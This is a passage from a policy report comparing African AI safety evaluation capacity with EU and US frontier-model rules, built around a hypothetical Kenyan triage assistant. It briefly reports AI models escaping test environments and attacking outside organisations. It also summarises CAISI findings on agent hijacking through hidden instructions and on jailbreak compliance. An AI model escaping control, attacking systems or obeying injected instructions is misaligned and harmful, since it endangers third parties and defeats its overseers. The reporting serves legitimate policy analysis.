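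Ireri and colleagues give a higher estimate. They say a project using 50 million tokens could cost $6,000 a month, but at their own price of $10 per million tokens it would cost $500. The $6,000 may be the cost for a year. The hardware costs they list are a bigger obstacle. A computer that can run a mid-sized open-weight model costs $4,500 to $9,000, and equipment for the largest models costs $40,000 to $300,000 or more, even refurbished. Testers can compress a model to fit on a cheaper machine. The compressed version may behave differently, but it is the right one to test if the clinic would run it anyway.

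Much of the testing software is free. Ireri and colleagues recommend Inspect, which the UK institute built and which lets an evaluator write a test once and run it on other models. Evaluators can also reuse published prompts. In July 2026 the mobile industry body GSMA and Zindi, an African data-science platform, published 4,216 prompts designed to elicit unsafe responses from models. They include prompts in Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* records more than 42,000 submitted attempts, so about one in ten passed the checks.

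An initial test can require even fewer resources. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B with 100 harmful requests in English and five other languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. The test took about two hours on one Apple computer. Software did the translating and marking, which makes the African-language results less reliable. The researchers also had to discard the copyright questions, a quarter of the set, because the model's poor Yoruba would have counted as good behaviour. It reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics at all.

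Local tests also take time to prepare. Ireri and colleagues warn that a detailed test may be finished only after the ministry has decided, while a quick one may miss local details. It would make sense for the clinic to run the screening before signing a contract and the tablet trial before any real patient depends on the tool.

### Kenya's seat in the network

Kenya joined the international AI safety network at its launch in San Francisco in November 2024 and is its only African member. Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports that Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, represented the country. His office is part of the Office of the President and the foreign affairs department. Opoku's admiring essay, *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*, calls the office Kenya's diplomatic mission for emerging technologies.

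A diplomatic office can win a seat, but it is less clear who does the technical work. The network's reports credit their Swahili sections to "Kenya AISI". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) estimates that four Kenyans co-wrote each of two reports. It describes Kenya AISI as having a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented computing power of its own. Neither Kenya AISI's budget nor its exact place in the government appears to be public. When researchers presented the International AI Safety Report at a Kenyan university in September 2026, someone from another office, the ICT Security Directorate, represented the government (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*).

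In late 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator for 2026. The new name omits the word "safety", and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a new focus on the science of measurement. The members agree that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures. They completed their first guide for outside evaluators around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, and evaluators in non-member countries can use it too.

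#### Ten Kenyan tasks on a Singaporean platform

The network has published three joint tests. In the first, in November 2024, the US institute tested a Llama model in 14 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, with no recorded African participation in the analysis. In the ten-language test in early 2025, Singapore ran the models, and the Kenyan team checked and analysed the Swahili replies.

Kenya did much more in the third exercise, which tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using other software) in July 2025. The Kenyan team built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools an agent would need to attempt them. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of user in the Swahili tests. Some were openly malicious, some gave ambiguous or risky instructions in good faith, and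 some made innocent requests that could do harm if the agent carried them out carelessly.

Kenya and one other country were the only ones outside the exercise's leadership to contribute new tasks. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and wrote the marking guide. Of the four countries outside the leadership that helped substantially with the design, only Kenya has no record of running a model.

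Adan and colleagues use this case to distinguish two kinds of control. "Design authority" is control over a test's content and marking, and "infrastructure authority" is control over the computers, money and model access the test needs. Kenya gained some design authority between exercises but no infrastructure authority. It has no documented right to rerun its own tasks on a newer model.

This might be a sensible division of labour. Canada, which is far richer, also has no recorded model runs in any of the three exercises, and Adan and colleagues accept that some roles may have gone unreported. At the prices above, almost any government could afford the computing for a small test through an API. If Kenya AISI has not run a test of its own, it more likely lacked staff time or an instruction to do so.

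The arrangement still has a drawback, because the Kenyan reviewers were well placed to notice errors in the automated marking, but the marking system belonged to someone else. In the agent exercise, automated markers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model that did the marking, and Swahili was among the three languages with the most disagreement.

In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru praise the Kenyan work's methods but point out that its tests of fraud and leaked information do not measure whether a model produces harmful text in Swahili or can be tricked. Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes also warn, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), against treating the results as a sign that any model is safe or suitable for release.

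### The Communications Authority's sandbox

Kenya's communications regulator runs a regulatory sandbox, a scheme that lets companies test new products under supervision with some rules relaxed. The Communications Authority of Kenya's *Regulatory Sandbox* lists telemedicine platforms and AI services for the telecoms sector among the products that qualify. The Nairobi firm could probably apply with its triage assistant, at least if the regulator treated it as telemedicine.

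The US developer could not easily take part. Under the Communications Authority of Kenya's *Eligibility Requirements*, applicants need a company incorporated in Kenya or a licence from a communications regulator in an equivalent jurisdiction. They must also intend to offer the product in Kenya afterwards. In practice, the regulator would see the local firm's product and only as much of the model as the firm can see.

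The company tests its own product during a pilot of 6 to 12 months, while the regulator watches and advises. The pilot could be a good way to learn what happens when the clinic's connection drops, which few laboratory tests cover. It would reveal little about the model's medical judgment unless the regulator brought in clinicians. The required documents include company papers, the managers' CVs, a business model and an exit plan, but no safety test.

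Few companies have used the scheme. Datasphere Initiative's *Kenya's ICT Sandbox*, an undated profile, reports three applications since 2023, one accepted and two under consideration. The regulator invited new applications for 2026/27 by 30 July, including for uses of AI in communications (Dawan Africa's *CA opens regulatory sandbox for tech innovators* (2026)). Entry is voluntary, so a firm that expects its product to do badly need not apply.

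### New centres in Cape Town and Mbabane

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security opened at the University of Cape Town in 2025. The university set it up with the Global Center on AI Governance. The British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre support it. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) describes the hub's purpose as research and collaboration to reduce harm from AI, covering reliable operation and defence against deliberate attacks.

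The hub has researchers and local knowledge, but there is no public sign yet that it has tested a frontier model, and as a university centre it has no power over anyone who sells one. Its best-known work on testing is the paper by Ireri and colleagues. Four of the nine authors belong to both the hub and the ILINA Program, an AI safety research group, so the two are not fully separate. A natural next step would be for these researchers to run one of the tests they describe.

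Eswatini has a much newer centre, the AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence, which the Eswatini Standards Authority and a partner organisation, AICE Africa, launched in Mbabane on 27 October 2026. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) reports that the authority provides leadership and expertise in standards, and AICE Africa provides technical work and training.

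The partners want a laboratory that would assess AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure. This is close to what the Kisumu clinic needs, but it is still a proposal. The centre's first job is to modernise the standards authority, partly with an AI platform called EswasaOne. Certification may follow once the centre has qualified staff, proven methods and accreditation. Nobody has announced any legal power for the centre to ban a product.

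One of the two standards it plans to use, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. A software firm could meet it by keeping good records and assigning responsibilities clearly, and still sell an assistant that misreads *homa*, so the centre would also need to test the assistant's answers. If AICE Africa helps to build EswasaOne and later helps to assess AI products, somebody else should assess EswasaOne.

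### Researchers who have run the tests

African researchers have already tested imported frontier models. Masakhane, a research community that works on African languages, translated two sets of English questions, one on science and one on common falsehoods, into six African languages for a project called Uhura. It then used them to test OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The project could not have continued on the same terms without OpenAI's support, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

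Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, including Kenya's two joint exercises and Uhura. All twelve relied on temporary resources. IrokoBench, which covers 17 African languages, drew on five separate sources of money, credits or access. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make researchers apply again for each project, and none of the commercial programmes discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. A team that tests this year's model may therefore have no means of testing its replacement.

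Only two of the projects earned a "high" rating for independence. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition using about 20 hours of foundation-funded computing on high-end processors. A South African university team labeled the sentiment of more than 115,000 tweets using volunteers, its own computers and some paid cloud services.

These two projects are encouraging because they cost little, but neither tested the safety of a closed frontier model. African teams seem to have the most independence when they study models they can train or run themselves, and the least when they study the imported models that raise most of the safety questions. The ratings also depend on Adan and colleagues' debatable choice to treat a foundation's grant as something the evaluator controls and a company's credits as something it only partly controls, though either may end when the project does. They acknowledge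 that their definition of independence already includes the ability to run tests, so the link they find between independence and control of resources partly follows from that definition.

### Access before release

None of the twelve projects documents access to an unreleased closed model or to a closed model's inner workings. The British and American institutes have tested some models before release. The Eastleigh Voice's *Why Kenyans should care as the US tests AI tools* reports that the US government has asked Google, Microsoft and xAI for access to unreleased models. Kenyans may benefit indirectly, since a fault fixed before release is fixed for everyone, but American testers have little reason to look for faults that appear only in Dholuo.

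Early access to a model matters most when the potential harm is severe. If a model gives instructions for a weapon when asked in Hausa, a warning after release comes too late to stop anyone who has already asked. With the triage assistant, the clinic loses little by testing the model a month after release, as long as no nurse uses it before then.

### Who could stop a deployment?

| Body | Has it tested an imported model? | Could its findings stop a deployment? |
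|---|---|---|
| Kenya AISI | It wrote tasks and graded replies; other institutes ran the models | No known power |
| Communications Authority's sandbox | It supervises companies' own trials | It can turn down an applicant, but entry is voluntary |
| African Hub, Cape Town | No published test | No |
| Eswatini's standards centre | No; the laboratory is a proposal | No; certification is under study |
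| ILINA Program | It has published guidance on testing | No |
| Masakhane | Yes, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic | No |

Courts, regulators and the ministries that buy or accept AI tools have the power to stop a deployment. But none of them is known to have tested a language model, and none is required to read the test results that Masakhane or Kenya AISI publishes.

A contract could connect the two groups without a new law. County governments run most of Kenya's public clinics, so the county that includes Kisumu could pay a university team and local clinicians to test the assistant. The county and the Nairobi firm could agree to keep the assistant off the tablets until it passes, and to remove it if a later version fails. The developer in the United States would not have to consent, because the testers would use the same paid access as the product. The county would need perhaps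 $5,000 for the first two stages, plus staff time for the trial. Someone would also have to be willing to tell a clinic with one nurse that it can't have the tool yet.

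## How do the EU and the United States govern frontier models, and whom does that protect?

None of the African bodies that have tested AI models can keep one off the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has been able to demand access to a model and restrict its sale since 2 August 2026. The EU is a useful comparison because it is also an importer. France has Mistral, but most of the frontier AI that Europeans use comes from the United States or China. The experts who drafted the EU's safety code named three American models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as examples of the most advanced models sold in the EU in July 2025.

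### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which Kenya's bill lacks. According to the European Commission, these rules apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. They also cover free models supplied as part of a commercial activity. Alibaba would therefore probably have duties in the EU when it posts Qwen's weights online. Kenya's bill leaves open whether Alibaba would have duties in Kenya for doing the same.

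According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. The Act also makes developers give technical information to firms that build products on their models, so a software firm in Lisbon can demand documents that the Nairobi firm can only request. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of this paperwork unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

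Systemic risks are risks that are specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, a model is classified as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Commission can also classify a model this way by decision.

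A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply a model's parameters by the number of tokens in its training data, then by six. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models in the Hausa medical study, has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek's later models may come closer or pass it. The rule therefore leaves out the small models that a clinic with a poor connection would run, and some large ones.

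The threshold may also cover more models than its designers wanted. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice, the experts who led the drafting say they expected the strictest duties to cover only 5 to 15 companies. They cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years and want the Commission to update the threshold. Raising it would exempt even more of the models Africans use from the strict rules.

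#### The Code of Practice

The Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets its binding duties under the Act. Companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. The Commission's 2025 list included no large Chinese developer.

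Before placing a model with systemic risk on the market, a signatory must identify the risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It must always consider four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Wrong medical advice is not one of the four, and unreliable performance appears only in a longer list of things that might contribute to a systemic risk.

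Signatories to the Code normally have to bring in outside evaluators as well as run their own tests. The evaluators should get enough time, at least 20 working days for most tests, and, where appropriate, access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. A signatory, whether European or American, can skip the outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

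The Code also calls for "external validity", meaning that test results should be a good guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer can show this by recording how the test environment differs from real use. The portability gap that Ireri and colleagues describe is a lack of external validity. A developer that applied the requirement to its African customers would record that it had tested in English, on a fast connection, with no nurse present. But the Code concerns risks to the EU, so a developer could meet it without considering how the model is used in Kisumu.

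#### A representative with a mandate

A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing its model on the market there. The appointment must be in writing, and the developer must enable the representative to do the job, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The representative keeps the model's documentation and deals with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

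An EU representative has a written mandate from the developer, so the Commission does not have to prove that the two are connected. Nigeria's advertising regulator failed to prove such a connection between Facebook and Facebook's local company. Developers of open-weight models without systemic risk do not need a representative, so the developers of the small models in the Hausa study are probably exempt.

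#### Ten days to report a death

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines for these reports, which start when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Consequence | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
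| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or protected rights | 15 days |

If the triage clinic were in Lisbon and the developer learned or reasonably suspected on 1 March that its model had contributed to a child's death, the first report would be due by 11 March. The developer would then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

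### The Commission's powers, and their first test

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish developers that ignored them. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, require safeguards, and restrict, withdraw or recall models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) also lists the Commission's powers over AI uses that the Act bans.

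Under the European Commission's *Article 101* text, a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or up to €15 million if that turnover was below €500 million. A developer can face the same fine for refusing to give the Commission access to a model, so the Commission has a much better chance of examining a closed model than any African regulator does.

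The European Commission says it will usually start with technical discussions and use its formal powers if those are not enough. It may have too few staff to do otherwise. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and qualified outside evaluators as even scarcer, and cites a recommendation to employ at least 160 people on this work by 2030. The Code's drafters had asked for 100 in the safety unit alone. The EU evidently finds it hard to staff a frontier-model regulator, even with its budget and several universities that train the specialists.

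OpenAI and Anthropic may become the first serious test of EU enforcement. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not opened a formal investigation into either company.

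The Act exempts research, so it may not cover the two incidents, which both happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already questioning the law's reach in October. The counterargument is that a developer has to assess risks throughout a model's development, so letting an agent escape could show that its assessment was inadequate. The Code supports this reading because it also calls for signatories to manage risks before release. But the Code cannot extend the Act. If the exemption covers these tests, the Commission will have much less power over the stage at which a model may be least controlled.

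The Commission also asked whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU. A hospital in Nairobi would want to know whether they had affected any in Kenya, but no Kenyan authority has a comparable power to ask.

The EU has separate rules for high-risk systems, including some used in healthcare. Christoph explains that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus was to delay these rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The date for the general-purpose model rules did not change. For now, the EU has stronger powers over general-purpose models than over some products that use them, while Kenya's bill would do roughly the reverse.

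### Two American states

Most of the companies whose closed models Africa imports are based in the United States, so US authorities can question their staff and inspect their offices. Yet the most specific US safety laws are state laws in California and New York, and both focus on disclosure.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States and notes that the governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

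These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model or substantially changing an existing one, they must also publish a report on the model, including its intended uses, restrictions and supported languages, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law gives the state no power to test a model before release or withdraw it afterwards.

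New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) will take effect on 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026. The amendments moved it closer to California's law, and both laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

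New York will have a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, at 72 hours. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, written before the amendments, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

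The New York law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to Pozza and colleagues. That wording could cover Chinese models that New Yorkers use, but the computing threshold of 10^26 operations would exclude many of them. By the estimate above, DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of that amount, so it would not create duties for its developer under either law.

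### Washington tests by agreement

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, but Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A House draft from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). A safety group complained that the draft would do too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

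Senate negotiators have worked on a stronger draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state laws. The wording matters to African buyers. A federal power to block a dangerous model could protect people everywhere by stopping its release, but a law that only cancelled the states' rules might take away the public reports that a ministry in Nairobi can read today.

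Federal testing of American models depends on the developers' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, continues the work of the former US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The testers focus on national security threats, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They can warn a company about a flaw in time to fix it, but the agreements give them no power to stop a release.

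### When America is the importer

The American government cannot supervise the training of Chinese models, so it tests them after release and decides which ones its staff may use. An African government might treat any foreign model in much the same way.

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. One security test measured "agent hijacking", in which someone hides instructions in material an AI agent reads to make it follow them instead of its user's. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow such instructions. In a separate test, the evaluators made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The DeepSeek model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the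 American models.

These results are relevant to African buyers of DeepSeek products because an agent with access to a hospital's email or records could do damage if it obeyed a stranger's hidden instructions. They are less relevant to the Kisumu assistant, which only ranks patients, and CAISI reported no results in African languages. The Commerce Department wants American companies to sell more AI, which is a good reason to check its findings about a Chinese rival. Any African team with the right computers could check them, because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

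In January and February 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state-owned devices, and the US Navy told its personnel not to use it. Members of Congress proposed a similar ban for federal agencies. The main worry was that DeepSeek's app would send government data to China, so these rules protect that data much more than they protect patients. A Texas official could still use the app on a personal phone, and a private clinic in Houston could still build a product on the model.

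An employer can impose such a ban on its own equipment without an AI law or the developer's cooperation, so a Kenyan ministry could already impose one. European authorities have also applied existing powers to new models. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

### The rules side by side

In the table, the European and Californian rules are in force, New York's take effect in January 2027, and the African ones are still bills and not yet binding.

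| | EU | California and New York | Kenyan and Nigerian bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A general-purpose model on the EU market; stricter duties above 10^25 operations | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Mainly how people use a system and how much harm it could do |
| Who has the main duties | The developer | The developer | The local provider and deployer in Kenya; developers and deployers in Nigeria |
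| Testing | The developer tests for systemic risks, usually with outside evaluators under the Code; the Commission can run its own tests | The developer publishes its framework and assessments | A risk assessment before high-risk use in Kenya; audits by the regulator in Nigeria |
| Incident reports | To the AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the Code | To a state office, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York; faster for imminent danger in California | No duty to report incidents as they happen in Kenya's bill |
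| Main sanction | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or withdrawal | $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | About $39,000 in Kenya, with possible prison; 2% of Nigerian revenue or ₦10 million, and suspension, in Nigeria |

The largest practical difference is who has to act. If a model misreads medical emergencies, EU law lets the Commission question someone responsible for the model itself, while Kenya's bill would mostly let the commissioner question a clinic and a software firm, neither of which trained the model.

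#### $600 million or $200,000

Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year worldwide, including $10 million in Nigeria. The EU's maximum fine would be 3% of $20 billion, or $600 million. If Nigeria's bill passed with a cap of 2% of revenue earned in the country, Nigeria's maximum fine would be $200,000.

The European fine is 3,000 times as large as the Nigerian one. The higher percentage accounts for a factor of 1.5, and counting worldwide revenue instead of Nigerian revenue accounts for the remaining factor of 2,000. California's $1 million penalty falls between the two, and this developer would earn that much in less than half an hour.

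Nigeria could base the fines in its own bill on worldwide revenue. At 2%, the maximum fine would be $400 million, or forty years of the developer's Nigerian sales. The developer would be better off leaving, and a regulator that wanted Nigerians to keep the service might never dare to impose the fine. If the same developer earned $5 billion a year in the EU, a $600 million fine would equal about six weeks of its sales there, and it would have good reason to stay. The EU's threat is therefore credible mostly because of the size of its market, which African lawmakers cannot match by changing how fines are calculated.

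### Which safeguards reach Kisumu

A Kenyan patient could benefit from foreign rules without having any rights under them. If a European requirement or an American test leads a company to fix its model, and the company sells the same model everywhere, Kenyan users get the fix too. This probably happens often, because training separate models for Europe and Africa would be expensive, but it depends on where in the system the company puts the fix.

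| Safeguard | With a closed model, through an API | With open weights, run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material removed from training data | Reaches African users | Reaches them, though somebody could train the model on such material again |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Reaches them, but may work less well in some languages | The same, and a user can remove it |
| Filters and monitoring on the developer's servers | Reach them if the developer applies them worldwide | Do not reach them |
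| Public safety reports | Anyone can read them | Anyone can read them, if the developer has to write one |
| An order to restrict or withdraw the model | Applies to the EU market | Applies to the EU market; copies elsewhere keep working |

Fixes for the worst dangers should protect users abroad most reliably. A developer that removes a model's ability to help with a biological weapon removes it for users in Lagos too. Refusals are less certain to protect them, since a European evaluator who tested only in English and French would have missed the partial refusals that the Kenyan team found in Swahili.

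An EU order to withdraw a model may not apply outside the EU. In the European Commission's *Article 3* text, making a model available "on the market" means supplying it on the EU's market. If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model, the developer could still offer it in Kenya through an API. A careful company would probably withdraw it everywhere because of the publicity, but the order would not require it to.

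The timing of a release could also leave Africans less protected. The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on sale in the EU. A developer that found this slow could launch in Kenya first, and the nurse in Kisumu would be using the model before outside evaluators in Europe had finished assessing it. A company might do this without bad intentions, because it had fewer documents to prepare for Kenya.

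Published information reaches people in other countries more easily than most safeguards do. The Nairobi firm can download the report that California requires and check whether the developer lists Swahili and Dholuo as supported languages. If Dholuo is missing, the firm should at least run its own test before selling to Kisumu. Even if Dholuo is listed, the firm learns little about how well the model handles an emergency in that language.

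Christoph argues that regulators, too, could build on the EU's work if it produced "portable compliance information". The most useful information is currently confidential. Signatories send the AI Office detailed reports on their models but publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the Code may shape what people around the world demand of frontier developers. A Kenyan county could copy the Code's requirement for outside evaluators into a contract without waiting for the EU to share any information.

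The Nairobi firm's lack of documents is harder to solve this way. A European firm has a right to technical information because it is a "provider" of AI systems, a term the Act's definitions tie to the Union, so a firm that sells only in Kenya does not qualify. If it began selling the same assistant in Portugal, it could ask for the documents, but it would also take on European duties.

### Whose harm counts

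The EU AI Act requires developers to assess systemic risks "at Union level" (as reprinted by Mishcon de Reya), and its definition of systemic risk requires a significant impact on the EU market. A new virus that someone designed with a model's help would meet that test wherever it first appeared, because it could spread to Europe. Incitement in Hausa that led to killings in one Nigerian state probably would not, even if thousands of people died.

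The definition of a serious incident is wider, as it includes "the death of a person" without specifying where the person was. Read literally, it covers the child in Kisumu if the model has systemic risk and contributed to the death. A developer could argue that the Act exists to protect people in the Union and that its other terms refer to the Union market. That argument may well be right, but no court has decided the question. A developer that reported the death anyway would risk little, because under the Code reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

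California's law instead defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, as Ireri and colleagues report. The harm must come from a single incident of one of three kinds: expert help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The definition does not require the victims to be American.

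If somebody used a frontier model to make a chemical weapon and killed 60 people at a market in Kisumu, the deaths would therefore count toward California's threshold. Sixty deaths caused by the triage assistant's mistakes in 200 clinics over a year would not, because of how the patients died. The threshold itself is much lower than the thousands of deaths that Ireri and colleagues propose for African evaluations.

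New York's original text set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. The amended law shares some of California's definitions. A cyberattack that wrecked equipment in every hospital in a poor country might cause less than $1 billion in damages, while much less physical destruction in Los Angeles could exceed that amount.

The federal tests have no such threshold, but they are meant to protect American national security. They would probably show whether a model could attack an electricity grid in Texas or Kenya, but not whether it makes mistakes in triage.

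### Who receives the reports

Suppose criminals use a closed frontier model to attack a Mombasa hospital's computers, and the developer discovers this in its logs. If the attack qualifies as a serious incident under EU rules, the developer has five days to tell the AI Office. It might also have to tell New York's financial department within three days, if the case met that state's definition, and California's emergency office within 15. None of these rules requires the developer to tell Kenya, so the hospital would know that its computers had failed but might never learn that a model had helped the attackers.

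The regulators abroad could not simply publish what they had received. EU law protects confidential information in the reports to the AI Office, and California exempts incident reports from its public records law, as Plural Policy explains. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a report that described how the criminals got around the model's safeguards would help others do the same. But a Kenyan regulator could also keep the information confidential, and would have a better use for it than most of the officials who now receive it.

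From January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual report that combines and anonymises details of the incidents. A Kenyan official could learn from it that models had been used in several attacks on hospitals, though perhaps not which model or how. The international network that Kenya belongs to is not known to pass on incident reports.

Information can move more easily in the other direction. California's law lets the public, as well as developers, report incidents. Signatories to the EU's Code must help users, firms that build on their models and other third parties report incidents, and tell them about any direct channel for doing so. They must also look for incidents in news stories, research papers and social media. The Nairobi firm could therefore write to the developer about *homa* today, and the developer would have to consider the report if the error had contributed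 to a death that the Code covers. The developer would not have to tell the firm whether clinics in Uganda or Tanzania had already reported the same mistake.

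## Should African states rely on foreign regulators, copy their laws or pool their own capacity?

If clinics in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania all reported the *homa* error to one African office, its staff could see the pattern without the developer's help. No such office exists, and the people who shape African AI policy disagree about whether governments should create one. Some would rather spend the money on adopting AI. Others would rely on foreign tests, pass a law like the EU's, or develop African models to depend less on foreign companies.

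### Adoption first

Lacina Koné heads Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries that promotes digital development. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) quotes Koné's warning that not investing in AI would mean "a definite economic setback" and ever more dependence on the United States and China. The paper also cites an estimate that AI will add $2.9 trillion to the African economy by 2030. That estimate deserves little weight, because the continent produces roughly that much in a year.

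The case for adoption is stronger at the level of a single clinic. In the Rwandan study, the best models' answers scored higher than those of local clinicians. If a tool that good were available in Kisumu, a child could die while a clinic waited for a safety test. Iluobe and Selvan describe how safety then starts to look like a "luxury good" that a country buys after meeting more basic needs.

They reject this view for two reasons. Disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already happening, so a government cannot wait until it is richer to address them. Early choices about suppliers, infrastructure and standards are also hard to reverse. A ministry that builds its clinics' records around one company's model may find in five years that it cannot afford to switch. Iluobe and Selvan add that large technology firms influence which issues governments treat as urgent, and they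 conclude that the trade-off between innovation and safety is "largely artificial".

That conclusion goes too far, because delaying a good tool does harm. Suppose a ministry plans to use an assistant in 200 clinics for two years. A good assistant would save four lives a month across all the clinics. One that works badly in the local languages would cause four deaths a month, and nobody would notice because the deaths would be so scattered. A two-month test before the launch would mean eight preventable deaths if the assistant is good, but would prevent 96 deaths if it is bad. On these invented numbers, the test is worth the delay if the chance of a bad assistant is above about 8%.

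All five small models in the Hausa medical study did badly, so the chance is probably far higher than 8% for a model of that kind. It may be lower for a leading model in Swahili, and the ministry might do better to start using such a model in a few clinics and test it along the way.

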